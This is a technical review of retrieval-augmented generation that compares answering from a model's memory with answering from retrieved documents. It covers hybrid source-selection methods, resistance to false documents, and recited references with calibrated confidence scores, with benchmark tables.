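A model's memory is most useful for subjects that appear often in its training data. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues showed this with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects ranging from famous to obscure. They measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. The language models of the time answered questions about popular subjects fairly well from memory but did badly on obscure ones. Retrieval helped most with the obscure subjects and could lower accuracy on the most popular ones.

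In the break-even inequality, popularity raises $P_{\text{param}}$, so the search has to be more reliable to be worth using. The same trend appears across Chen and colleagues' question sets. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-72B answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on the trivia set TriviaQA, and retrieval added 1.8 points. On SQuAD, it answered 18.7% correctly without retrieval, and retrieval added 11.1 points.

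Memory beat retrieval on only one of the question sets tested, WebQuestions, and the gap there was small enough for the result to depend on the scoring method. Retrieval lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 25.4% to 22.9% by exact match, which requires the same wording as the reference answer. But it raised the model's score from 39.6 to 41.0 by a more forgiving measure, which counts the words shared with the reference answer.

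### Specialist collections

Cho and Lee's tests with GPT-5 Mini show how much the balance depends on the domain. They wrote questions from company financial reports, US federal law, patents and Wikipedia, each requiring between one and four separate facts. The first column of figures gives the share of questions for which the top ten passages contained every necessary fact:

| Collection | All facts retrieved | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with retrieval | Gain |
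|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.9% | 73.7% | 80.8% | 7.1 |
| Finance | 42.5% | 42.3% | 55.9% | 13.5 |
| Law | 34.8% | 26.1% | 45.8% | 19.7 |
| Patents | 60.6% | 25.0% | 58.4% | 33.4 |

Retrieval beat memory in every domain. It found all the facts most often on Wikipedia, but it helped least there because GPT-5 Mini could already answer most of the questions from memory. The law questions had the worst retrieval but the second-largest gain. Poor retrieval can therefore still beat memory by a wide margin if the model can answer few questions about the subject on its own.

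Patents had the largest gain, though the model had more trouble using the evidence. When the search had found all the facts, the model correctly answered 71.3% of the patent questions it could not answer from memory, compared with 82% to 83% for finance and law. Technical material lowered $P_{\text{gen}}$ but lowered $P_{\text{param}}$ much more.

Specialist collections are hard to search because many of their passages are nearly identical. Companies repeat the same legal wording in their reports each year, and laws reuse standard phrases. With one of the best retrievers, Qwen3-8B, the share of questions with every fact retrieved was lowest for law, where passages were most alike, and highest for Wikipedia, where they were least alike. (There are only four domains, so similarity may not be the whole explanation.)

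The problem grows with the number of facts a question requires. For finance questions that need one fact, the same retriever put the evidence in its top ten 90.1% of the time. For questions that need four, it found all four only 8.5% of the time, compared with 66.4% on Wikipedia. Cho and Lee suggest that near-duplicates repeat the same fact in the results and push out the others. Memory could conceivably beat retrieval on the hardest of these questions, but Cho and Lee report accuracy only for each domain as a whole. A model that has to recall four facts also has more chances to get one wrong.

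### Larger models and larger collections

A larger model usually remembers more, which favours memory, but it may also use retrieved text better. In the break-even inequality, both $P_{\text{param}}$ and $P_{\text{gen}}$ rise. In Chen and colleagues' test, the first effect was stronger:

| Model | From memory | With retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8% | 35.8% | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.9% | 38.8% | 7.0 |

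Model size alone does not determine whether memory beats retrieval. The larger model scored 9 points higher than the smaller one from memory but only 3 points higher with retrieval. If this trend continued, a large enough model would do better without search. But Astaraki and colleagues' much larger models, which could search repeatedly, gained over 40 points from retrieval on hard chemistry questions.

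Singh and colleagues found that whether retrieval helps smaller or larger models more can depend on the measure. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, which let them control how much text each model had seen. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more for smaller models on seven of nine question sets. But it raised accuracy more for larger models on all six multiple-choice sets where they could fit a trend in accuracy.

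The two measures can disagree because a model can give more probability to the right answer without choosing it. For example, a passage about the Treaty of Paris might raise the probability of both 1782 and 1783. A model that favored 1782 would switch to the correct year, 1783, only if 1783 became the more probable of the two. Singh and colleagues found that the trend usually reversed once they accounted for competing answers, which fits this explanation. Accuracy is the more relevant measure for someone deciding whether to add search to a system.

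The experiment also compared training the model on additional text with adding that text to the search collection. For models that had seen little text, adding to the search collection was a poor substitute for further training. Beyond about five tokens of training text per parameter, each token in the search collection could replace several tokens of training. Most current models have trained on far more text than that, so the result suggests that search remains useful after extensive training. However, this result is based on the probability of the correct answer, and the total benefit can still be small for a model that already does well.

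Huang and colleagues' RepliQA results suggested that a larger collection may make citing from memory harder. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found that retrieval needed only a fairly small collection. It typically reached 91% of its largest observed benefit when the collection had as many tokens as the model had parameters, and expanding the collection to up to 20 times that size added little.

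That result may not apply to a company's records or a scientific archive. Singh and colleagues searched general web text, where many pages can help answer the same common question. If a fact appears in only one report, adding other documents can't make up for leaving that report out.

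## How do hybrid systems choose between memory and retrieved documents?

A hybrid system can judge whether the retrieved documents contain enough evidence, compare an answer from memory with one from retrieval, or learn in training when to ignore the documents. These methods help most when retrieval is poor, but none picks the right source every time. Huang and colleagues built two hybrids that can cite from both memory and retrieved documents. Researchers designed most of the other methods to improve answers and did not test the methods' citations.

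### Two hybrids that can cite from both sources

Both hybrids use a model that has already learned to cite from memory through Active Indexing.

*Hybrid Joint* is a single model that always receives five retrieved documents. To train it, Huang and colleagues turned each practice question into two examples, one with documents from the dense retriever and one with documents from BM25. The target was the correct answer with its citations in both cases, so the model also practised on questions whose documents lacked the evidence. When a user asks a question, the model:

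1. reads the documents and writes an assessment of whether they are sufficient;
2. answers from the documents, its memory or both, with citations.

The written assessment improved the results compared with answering straight away.

*Hybrid Fallback* tries retrieval first:

1. A model reads the five documents, with three worked examples in the prompt, and may abstain if it finds the documents insufficient.
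2. If it answers, the system returns that answer with citations to the documents.
3. If it abstains, Hybrid Joint takes over.

Fallback therefore uses memory only when its first step detects that the evidence is missing. Suppose someone asks when Britain and the United States signed the Treaty of Paris, and the search returns a page about the 1763 treaty of the same name. If the model accepts that page, Fallback answers "1763" and skips the step that could have recalled 1783. Joint could make the same mistake, but it can still draw on its memory after reading the page.

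### How much the hybrids gain

Huang and colleagues compare the hybrids with an *oracle selector*, a hypothetical system that always picks the better of the memory-only and retrieval-only outputs. Nobody could deploy it, because it needs to know the correct answer, but it measures the value of a perfect choice. These are the answer accuracies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen systems on RepliQA, the questions about invented documents:

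| System | Retrieval quality 1.0 | Retrieval quality 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better single source | 62.2% (retrieval) | 31.9% (memory) |
| Hybrid Joint | 59.2% | 36.1% |
| Hybrid Fallback | 62.5% | 32.9% |
| Oracle selector | 70.5% | 41.8% |

A useful summary is the share of the gap between the better single source and the oracle that a hybrid closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{better single source}}{\text{oracle} - \text{better single source}}$$

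At a quality of 1.0, this is $0.3 / 8.3$, or about 4%, for Fallback. It is negative for Joint (−36%) because Joint scores below retrieval alone. At a quality of 0.2, Joint closes $4.2 / 9.9$, or about 42%, and Fallback closes about 10%.

Huang and colleagues write that the hybrids generally perform best regardless of retrieval quality. This is true at a retrieval quality of 0.2, where both hybrids beat memory alone and retrieval alone. At 1.0, Fallback effectively ties with retrieval, leading by three questions out of 1,000, and Joint is 3 points behind. Which hybrid is better also depends on the retrieval quality, which a working system doesn't know in advance.

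The hybrids look more useful as insurance. If half of all questions came with good retrieval and half with poor retrieval, either hybrid would answer about 48% correctly, compared with 41% for retrieval alone and 32% for memory alone. (These figures cover answers only, so the gains in citation quality could be larger or smaller.)

### Where the gains come from

The totals hide large differences between the conflict slices, the questions that exactly one of the single-source systems gets right:

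| Which single source is right | Joint, quality 1.0 | Fallback, quality 1.0 | Joint, quality 0.2 | Fallback, quality 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only retrieval | 75.6% | 99.5% | 66.7% | 88.9% |
| Only memory | 51.8% | 6.0% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| Both or neither | 48.4% | 44.4% | 24.5% | 21.9% |

With good retrieval, Fallback almost always follows the documents. It correctly answered 6.0% (5 of 83) of the questions where only memory was right. With poor retrieval, it correctly answered 41.8% of such questions. Fallback can get these questions right only by handing them to Joint, so the scores allow a rough estimate of how often it did. If Joint is as accurate on these questions as on the rest of the slice, Fallback handed over about 12% of them at a retrieval quality of 1.0 and 72% at 0.2.

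The better retriever's documents were probably harder to recognise as insufficient, since Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages from a strong retriever are more distracting.

Joint makes the opposite mistake. At a quality of 1.0, it missed about a quarter of the questions that retrieval alone got right, which lowered its overall score by 9.4 points. It gained back 4.3 points on questions that only memory got right and 2.1 on the remaining questions, for a net loss of 3 points.

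At a quality of 0.2, where Joint scored 42%, both hybrids chose between sources worse than a fixed rule of always trusting memory. That rule would have scored 22.0 points on the conflict questions, the full size of the slice where only memory is right. Joint scored 19.4 ($0.099 \times 66.7 + 0.220 \times 58.2$), and Fallback scored 18.0. Joint came out ahead only because it did better on questions where the single sources were both right or both wrong, which left nothing to choose between. It answered 24.5% of these correctly, compared with 14.5% for the oracle.

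Joint can beat the oracle there because it writes a new answer, while the oracle only picks between two existing answers and fails when both are wrong. The oracle's score is therefore an upper limit for systems that select an answer, but not for hybrids in general.

Huang and colleagues attribute these extra correct answers to Joint's ability to combine partial evidence. For instance, a document might show which treaty ended the war while memory supplies the date. That is plausible, but Joint was also trained to answer from retrieved documents, whereas the retrieval-only system was given three worked examples. Any third attempt will also get some questions right that two earlier attempts missed. Giving the same document training to a model without Active Indexing would show how much of the gain comes from memory.

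### Skipping the search when memory seems reliable

Huang and colleagues suggest that future work try a hybrid that cites from memory when it is confident and searches when it is not, which reverses the order of Fallback. *PAIRS* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the team that proposed the break-even inequality, had already tried something similar for answering questions. Its model answers the question directly, then writes a background passage from memory and answers again with that passage in the prompt. The system searches only if the two answers differ, using both the question and the passage.

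Across six question sets, the system searched for 75.5% of the questions and averaged 35.0% accuracy by exact match, compared with 33.7% for ordinary retrieval. Using the improved search for every question gave 35.6%. Skipping about a quarter of the searches therefore saved work but slightly lowered accuracy, and the gain over ordinary retrieval came from the improved search.

Agreement between the two answers is weak evidence, because both come from the same model, which can repeat a mistake. A citing model could also check whether both attempts name the same title. In Naser's audit, a match was a good sign that the title was real. The system would still need to check that the document supports the claim.

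### Comparing two finished answers

Another option is to produce both answers and then choose. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, use the model's own probabilities to do this, with no extra training. Call the answer from memory $y_D$ and the answer from retrieval $y_R$. The method computes the average log-probability per token of each answer in three situations: given only the question ($\ell_D$), the question and the passages ($\ell_R$), and only the passages ($\ell_C$). It then calculates two margins:

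$$M_{\text{prior}} = \ell_D(y_R) - \ell_D(y_D)$$

$$M_{\text{bind}} = [\ell_R(y_R) - \ell_C(y_R)] - [\ell_R(y_D) - \ell_C(y_D)]$$

The first margin measures how plausible the retrieved answer is from memory, relative to the model's own answer. The second measures how much more the question raises the probability of the retrieved answer once the passages are in the prompt. Subtracting $\ell_C$ matters because a passage can make a name or date likely just by mentioning it. The system picks the retrieved answer if:

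$$M_{\text{prior}} + 0.5\,M_{\text{bind}} > -1.5$$

Suppose the model remembers 1782 as the date of the treaty and the passages lead it to answer 1783. If $M_{\text{prior}}$ is −1.0 and $M_{\text{bind}}$ is 1.5, the total is −0.25, and the system answers 1783. If the passages had mentioned 1783 only in another context, $M_{\text{bind}}$ might be −2.0. The total would then be −2.0, and the system would keep 1782, the answer from memory.

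Xu and colleagues tested the method on two sets of complex questions with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It closed 26% to 46% of the gap to the oracle by exact match, and 25% to 41% by word overlap. With it, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 34.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 29.3% from memory and 28.8% from retrieval. All of this gain, unlike Joint's 42%, comes from choosing between existing answers, because the method never writes a new one.

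It still often chooses the worse answer. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it picked the retrieved answer in 76% of the cases where that answer was better, but it picked the answer from memory in only 60% of the cases where that one was better, compared with 50% by chance. As with Fallback at a quality of 1.0, recognising when to disregard the documents was the harder task.

The method would be fairly easy to apply to a model trained with Active Indexing, since each answer could keep its own citations. But *Cited but Unused* (2026) points out that TrustMargin scores whole answers, and a long answer might need a retrieved passage for the 1776 declaration and memory for the 1783 treaty. A system would have to choose between memory and retrieval for each claim. The score also doesn't measure whether a citation supports its claim, so a correct answer from memory could be chosen even if it cites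 the wrong title.

### Grouping the passages that agree

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, let the model compare the evidence itself before it settles on an answer. Their method works through prompts alone:

1. The model writes a passage from memory, or none if it has no reliable information.
2. It receives this passage together with the retrieved ones, each with a label giving its source. It groups passages that agree, separates those that conflict and discards irrelevant ones.
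3. It proposes an answer for each group, compares their reliability and gives the best answer.

In one example, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage named Zachary Levi, but four retrieved documents named Jason Lee. The model gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, and correctly answered Lee.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with ten web search results per question, on general, biomedical and obscure topics:

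| Model | Memory only | Retrieval only | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5% | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3% | 53.7% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Large (128 billion parameters) | 51.1% | 54.7% | 59.9% |
| Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) | 40.2% | 48.3% | 51.3% |

On 19.2% of the questions, either Claude's memory or the retrieved documents gave the right answer, but not both. Memory was right on 47.4% of these and retrieval on 52.6%, so always trusting the same source would not do much better than chance. Astute RAG answered about 80% of these questions correctly.

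Only memory was right on about 9.1% of all questions ($0.192 \times 47.4$), which puts the oracle at 64.6%. Astute RAG gained 6.2 points, closing about 68% of the gap to the oracle ($6.2 / 9.1$). Roughly 5 of those points came from choosing the right source in conflicts. Astute RAG also correctly answered some questions that both sources had missed.

This is considerably better than either of Huang and colleagues' hybrids, but the tests differ in too many ways to credit the method alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a much stronger model than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, and the questions came from public sets that may have been in its training data.

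The method seems to need a strong model, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tested it with smaller models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method scored below ordinary retrieval on 10 of 11 question sets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the results were mixed, and on one set the method scored 1.65% while ordinary retrieval reached 24.4%. A score that low suggests the model often failed to give its answer in the expected format.

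The most useful part of Astute RAG for citations is its grouping step, which records the passages behind each candidate answer. The system could cite the retrieved documents in the winning group. It would need the source labels to do this, even though removing them lowered Gemini's accuracy only from 59.2% to 58.6%.

A passage recited from memory is harder to cite because it names no document. A model with Active Indexing could attach a title to it, and the system could then fetch that document and check the passage against it. Agreement between memory and a web page also deserves some caution, because the model may have learned the claim from that page or copies of it, in which case the two sources are not independent.

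### Training a model to resist false documents

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* trains the model itself to choose between memory and retrieved documents. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

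In standard reinforcement learning with retrieval, the model always sees the documents while it practises. If a false document makes every attempt wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. Knowledgeable-R1 also samples answers to the question without the documents. It then puts the documents back into the prompt and treats the answers from memory as if the model had given them there. Each of these answers gets a score that compares its reward $R_i$ with the pool $U$ of rewards from both kinds of attempt:

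$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(U)}{\text{std}(U) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four answers based on a false document are all wrong, while three of four answers from memory are right. The average reward is 0.375, so each correct answer from memory scores about +1.3. Training then makes the model more likely to give that answer even when it is shown the false document.

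Because documents usually help, answers from memory would lose most of these comparisons, and the model might stop using its memory. To prevent this, the method multiplies the negative scores of answers from memory by a factor that can be as low as 0.01.

The clearest test uses questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly without documents before this training. Ideally, adding documents would leave its accuracy at 100%:

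| Documents in the prompt | Ordinary prompt | Standard reinforcement learning | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, single-step questions | 94.0% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| False, single-step questions | 28.5% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| False, multi-step questions | 32.5% | 57.6% | 89.6% |
| Irrelevant | 83.6% | 84.4% | 83.2% |
| Useful mixed with distracting | 48.8% | 66.5% | 78.5% |

The method preserves far more of what the model knew, especially on multi-step questions with false documents. It improves little on standard reinforcement learning for single-step questions, and not at all when the documents are irrelevant.

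Knowledgeable-R1's extra resistance to false documents makes it slightly less accurate when the document is right. On one set of multi-step questions where the document was right and memory was wrong, it scored 69.1%, compared with 72.2% for standard reinforcement learning. When memory was right and the document was wrong, it scored 79.6%, compared with 46.5%. The method is therefore a good choice if false documents are common, but a poor one if most conflicts arise because the model's knowledge is out of date. The training data contained equal numbers of correct and false documents, a much higher share of false ones than most search systems would return. In another test, only 1% of the training documents were false, and the method still beat standard reinforcement learning on questions with false documents.

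Applying this to citations would require a different reward. The model has no explicit switch between sources, so a correct answer could have come from either memory or a passage. Software may not be able to determine which afterwards. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that existing attribution methods perform near chance at distinguishing the two. One could start with a model trained through Active Indexing and reward it for both a correct answer and a supporting citation. If rewarded only for the answer, it might learn to ignore a false passage when answering but still cite it.

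### Loading documents into temporary weights

Some systems blur the distinction between memory and retrieval by turning retrieved documents into weights. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied a method that trains a small add-on to the model for each document. The training material consists of the document, one rewritten version and three generated questions with answers. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves three documents and adds the corresponding changes $\Delta\theta_i$ to the model's weights $\theta$:

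$$\theta' = \theta + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \Delta\theta_i$$

The model can then answer without reading the documents, or the system can also put their text in the prompt. Tang and colleagues compared these options on four public question sets and on news from 2025 that the models could not have seen in training. For the news questions, they supplied the right passages instead of searching. These are the average accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

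| What the model receives | Public question sets | 2025 news |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Text only | 31.3% | 69.8% |
| Temporary weights only | 33.3% | 20.3% |
| Both | 34.4% | 77.2% |

The news results show that the weights hold few of the facts. This fits with Active Indexing, which needed far more practice material per document. Adding the weights to the text still raised accuracy by 7 points. Tang and colleagues suggest that the weights capture a document's general content and help the model find and connect details in the text.

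Part of that gain could come from practice in answering questions, so Tang and colleagues gave the text-only system a general add-on trained on similar questions. The combination of text and document weights still did better in five of six comparisons on multi-step questions. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 47.3% with the general add-on and 40.0% with the document weights.

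The combination also did better than text alone when Tang and colleagues replaced some or all of the retrieved passages with random ones, but random passages are among the least harmful kinds of noise. When the documents were false, the combination made the models more likely to repeat the false claim. Tang and colleagues count this as a success because their test measures faithfulness to the supplied text. In the Knowledgeable-R1 experiments, which draw on the same collection of false passages, ConFiQA, the same behaviour is scored as an error. A high faithfulness score is therefore not evidence that a system is protected against false pages.

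Storage is another obstacle. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each document's add-on takes up about 7 megabytes. Add-ons for the 21 million Wikipedia passages in Lewis and colleagues' original RAG system would take up nearly 150 terabytes.

Temporary weights would not give a model much ability to cite from memory. The system can list the three documents it loaded, but after it adds their weights together, it can't easily trace a fact to one of them. If the prompt also included the documents' text, the model could cite passages in the usual way, and a checker could compare each claim with the passage it cites.

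## What if the model writes out its own knowledge as a reference?

A model that writes out what it remembers can answer more questions when retrieval fails, and it can mark which claims did not come from a document, but the reader still has no source to check for those claims. Most retrieval systems give the model no way to mark a claim as remembered, so it usually attaches a passage number anyway, as *Cited but Unused* found. Shen and colleagues added a second kind of citation, the recited reference, for remembered claims.

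In their task, each sentence of the answer has to cite either an exact extract from a retrieved document or a recited reference with its confidence score, from 0 to 1. The model should refuse only if it can't answer the question from either the documents or its memory. *KbSD* (2026) uses the same four-way split to train models that search. These models are trained to combine the two sources if both are reliable, use the reliable one if only one is, and otherwise abstain.

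### A question with half its evidence missing

Shen and colleagues have the model write its response in a fixed format called RAEL (rational attribution and elaboration). Suppose the question is how many years passed between the Declaration of Independence and the Treaty of Paris that ended the war. Of the five retrieved documents, one dates the declaration, one covers the 1763 treaty of the same name, and none dates the later treaty. The response has four parts:

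1. *Context review.* Document II dates the declaration to 4 July 1776. Document IV is about an earlier treaty. The date of the later one is missing.
2. *Own knowledge.* The two countries probably signed in September 1783, though November 1782 is possible. (They signed preliminary terms that November, so the two dates are easy to confuse.)
3. *References.* The first is a phrase copied from Document II, "adopted on 4 July 1776". The second comes from memory: "Britain and the United States signed the Treaty of Paris on 3 September 1783", with a confidence of 0.8.
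4. *Answer.* About seven years passed, with citations to both references.

An entailment model checks whether the answer is correct and whether each reference supports its sentence. GPT-4o-mini also rates the references from 1 to 5 for how convincing and how concise they are. A reference containing only "signed in 1783" is quick to check but not very convincing, while a page on the negotiators' careers would make the date hard to find.

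### How INTRALIGN trains the model

Shen and colleagues' training method, INTRALIGN, builds its examples around what the target model already knows:

1. The target model writes several passages and several direct answers to each question without any documents. If any of them is right, the question counts as known.
2. Software sets the confidence score that the model should learn to state.
3. GPT-4o receives the documents, the sampled passages and the correct answer, and writes a model response in the RAEL format. Its instructions are to use the documents first and memory only to fill gaps. Software rejects responses with a wrong answer or an unsupported citation, and GPT-4o tries again.
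4. The target model receives only the question and the first two parts of that response, and has to write the references and answer itself. Software again rejects failures, which removes examples whose notes are no help to the model.
5. Of the remaining responses, the most convincing and concise one goes into the training set, which has about 1,000 questions.

The confidence score in step 2 is the share of the $k$ sampled passages that contain the correct answer:

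$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \phi(d_i, g)$$

Here $\phi(d_i, g)$ is 1 if passage $d_i$ entails the correct answer $g$, and 0 otherwise. If four of five passages give the right date for the treaty, the target is 0.8. Shen and colleagues took the idea from methods that measure how consistent a model's answers are, but their version is better because it measures whether the answers are correct. A model that gave the same wrong date five times would be perfectly consistent but would score 0 here.

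Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight. A response might contain 180 tokens of notes and answer but only two for the confidence score, so the model would have little reason to get the score right. INTRALIGN therefore maximises a weighted sum over the tokens $y_t$ of the response to an input $x$:

$$\sum_{t} W(\tau_t)\, \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The weight $W$ depends on the token's type $\tau_t$. Each token in the notes and the answer has a weight of 1. In total, the references weigh as much as the notes and answer combined, the confidence scores as much as the references, and the citation markers as much as the answer.

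For example, suppose a response has 150 tokens of notes, 30 of answer, 60 of references, 6 of citation markers and 2 of confidence. The references need a total weight of 180, or 3 per token. Each marker token gets a weight of 5, and each confidence token gets 90.

The rating of how convincing a text is makes this recipe questionable. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini define a convincing text as one that avoids raising doubts about its truthfulness, and the software hides names from it to stop it from using its own knowledge, so the rating rewards tone, logic and detail. INTRALIGN does require a correct answer first, but it then selects for passages that look trustworthy, and a reader with no source to check may rely on those same features. The rating does reflect human taste about as well as another person would, with a correlation of 0.53 with one human judge, compared with 0.58 between two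 judges.

### Does the confidence score match the facts?

Shen and colleagues measure this with *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They sort the $N$ recited references into $M$ bins by stated confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin, $P(B_m)$, with the share of its references that are true, $\text{fact}(B_m)$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \bigl|\text{fact}(B_m) - P(B_m)\bigr|$$

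Take ten recited references and two bins:

| Stated confidence | References | Average confidence | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Above 0.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The ECE, where zero is a perfect score, is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.2$, so the stated confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average.

A model can have a perfect ECE without showing the reader which references to doubt. Half of the ten references are true, so a model that gave each one a confidence of 0.5 would have an ECE of 0. AUROC measures how well confidence separates true items from false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, and guessing scores 0.5. Shen and colleagues report only ECE.

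With INTRALIGN, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.11, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for the same model with only two examples of the RAEL format in its prompt. A mismatch between the training target and the test may limit the improvement. In training, a passage counts in the model's favour if it contains the right answer, but the test counts a reference as true only if every fact in it is true. A passage with the right treaty date but the wrong signatory could therefore count in the model's favour in training and still be false in the test, so the target will tend to make the model overconfident.

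In a similar experiment, the results depended heavily on the training examples. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to state its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. The target confidence for each question was based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. Cacioli first trained the model only on questions it usually got right, and its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Nearly all of these examples had a high target confidence, so the model learned to state high confidence every time. When it was trained on all the questions, its AUROC rose to 0.77.

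That second result came from an unplanned follow-up on one small model, which also answered fewer trivia questions correctly afterwards. The model almost always gave a confidence of 5% or 95%, and those answers were right 22% and 77% of the time, respectively. The resulting ECE is about 0.18, worse than INTRALIGN's, even though the scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. INTRALIGN's filter is looser than Cacioli's first one because it counts a question as known if even one sample is correct. But it still rejects every response with a wrong answer, so its training set may contain few recited references that should get a very low score.

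### Results with and without evidence

The main comparison is with POSTCITE, which adds citations after the model has answered. For each sentence, POSTCITE cites the most similar retrieved document. If no document is similar enough, the model writes a passage from memory to cite instead. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B in the same three conditions as the earlier test of RECITE and FRONT:

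| What is available | INTRALIGN | POSTCITE | RAEL prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and knowledge | 75.9% | 71.6% | 62.9% |
| Evidence only | 69.1% | 63.3% | 48.1% |
| Knowledge only | 62.2% | 48.6% | 49.3% |

INTRALIGN's lead is clearest without retrieved evidence, where it is nearly 14 points. The other two gaps are less certain because both methods' scores varied by about 3 or 4 points between runs.

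INTRALIGN matches RECITE, which uses only memory, when the evidence is missing (62.2% against 61.5%), and is about 4 to 5 points ahead of FRONT, which cites only documents, when the evidence is present. So unlike Huang and colleagues' Hybrid Joint, it doesn't seem to lose accuracy with good retrieval in exchange for holding up better with poor retrieval. However, the documents in these tests either did or did not support the answer, and none were deliberately false.

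Most of the accuracy comes from the training, not the format. Without the format, INTRALIGN still scored 61.4% when only knowledge was available, compared with 36.4% for a model with neither the training nor the format. The format matters more for citations. With both evidence and knowledge available, removing it halved the share of fully supported sentences, from 63.7% to 31.6%. Removing the loss weights lowered that share to 50.4%.

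Support was usually better for recited references than for extracts. The first two columns below count only sentences with that type of citation, and the last also counts sentences with no citation as failures:

| What is available | Extracts | Recited references | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and knowledge | 67.6% | 85.8% | 63.7% |
| Evidence only | 44.5% | 88.0% | 51.8% |
| Knowledge only | 59.1% | 72.7% | 59.8% |

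Shen and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that models cite more faithfully when they use their own knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the model can word a recited reference to fit the answer it is about to give, whereas an extract has to match the wording of an existing document. A recited reference doesn't always support the answer, though. With the same model, POSTCITE's recited references supported their sentences only 31% to 36% of the time.

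The second row is suspicious because recited references had their highest score on questions for which every sample from memory had been wrong. Some of these references may cover a side fact that the model did know, and others may be retrieved text relabelled as memory, so a high score here is not evidence that the model knew the answer. INTRALIGN was also weaker than FRONT at quoting documents in this condition, with 44.5% of its sentences supported, compared with 68.6% for FRONT.

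Larger models do better, but the pattern is similar. Llama-3.1-70B with INTRALIGN scored 85.7%, 71.3% and 75.6% in the three conditions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with no training for this task, reached 90.6% with both sources available, yet its recited references supported only about half of their sentences. A model can evidently reason its way to the right answer and still cite badly. (None of these models is close to the frontier in late 2026.)

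When neither source could answer the question, the 8-billion-parameter model should have refused, but it did so only 28.8% of the time. This was still the best result among the methods tested.

### When does the model cite its memory?

The model recited more references as the documents became harder to use. Shen and colleagues compared questions whose documents contained the exact wording of the answer, questions whose documents only implied it, and questions with no supporting document. The share of citations to memory rose from the first group to the last. The training examples teach this pattern because GPT-4o was instructed to use memory only when the documents fell short.

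The effect of the model's own knowledge is less obvious. Shen and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the model had no, low or high knowledge of the subject. It cited memory most when its knowledge was low, which was the case for about 19% of the questions, and relied more on documents in the other two groups. With no knowledge, it has nothing useful to recite. They don't explain why it also relied more on documents when its knowledge was high, but subjects that a model knows well are often famous ones that documents also cover clearly, so it may have less need to recite anything.

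If this holds more widely, recited references will be most common where the model's memory is only partly reliable, which is also where a good confidence score matters most. Shen and colleagues suggest that models should rely more on memory for complex questions, but their figures show only what the model cited, not whether a different choice would have produced better answers.

The style of a document also matters. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote the documents to sound like posts on Reddit. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 63.9%, and the share of sentences with full support fell from 50.4% to 28.8%. Refusals rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, even though the evidence was supposed to be there. Some of the damage may come from errors in the rewriting. (The starting figures match those of the version without loss weights, which is why they are lower than INTRALIGN's main results.)

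### Consistency is not truth

The main objection to recited references is that they can make a false answer look well supported. Suppose the model confuses the final treaty with the preliminary terms. It recites that the two countries signed the Treaty of Paris on 30 November 1782, answers that about six years passed, and cites the passage. The passage supports the date in the answer, so the citation receives a full score. The reader has no title or link to check, and the extra detail may make the mistake more believable.

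The best defence of this approach is to compare it with a model that uses its memory without labelling it as memory. A recited reference gives the remembered claim in full, separately from the documented one, with a number for how uncertain it is. If a retrieved extract gives the date as 1776 and a recited passage gives 1782, the reader at least knows which date to check. Software can also check recited passages, as Shen and colleagues did by breaking each one into individual facts and testing them.

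This advantage depends on how good the confidence score is and whether anyone acts on it. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, 40% of the references it gives a confidence of 0.6 should be false. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it writes. A system could, for instance, search again or refuse whenever the confidence falls below 0.5. INTRALIGN trains the model to state its confidence but has no such rule.

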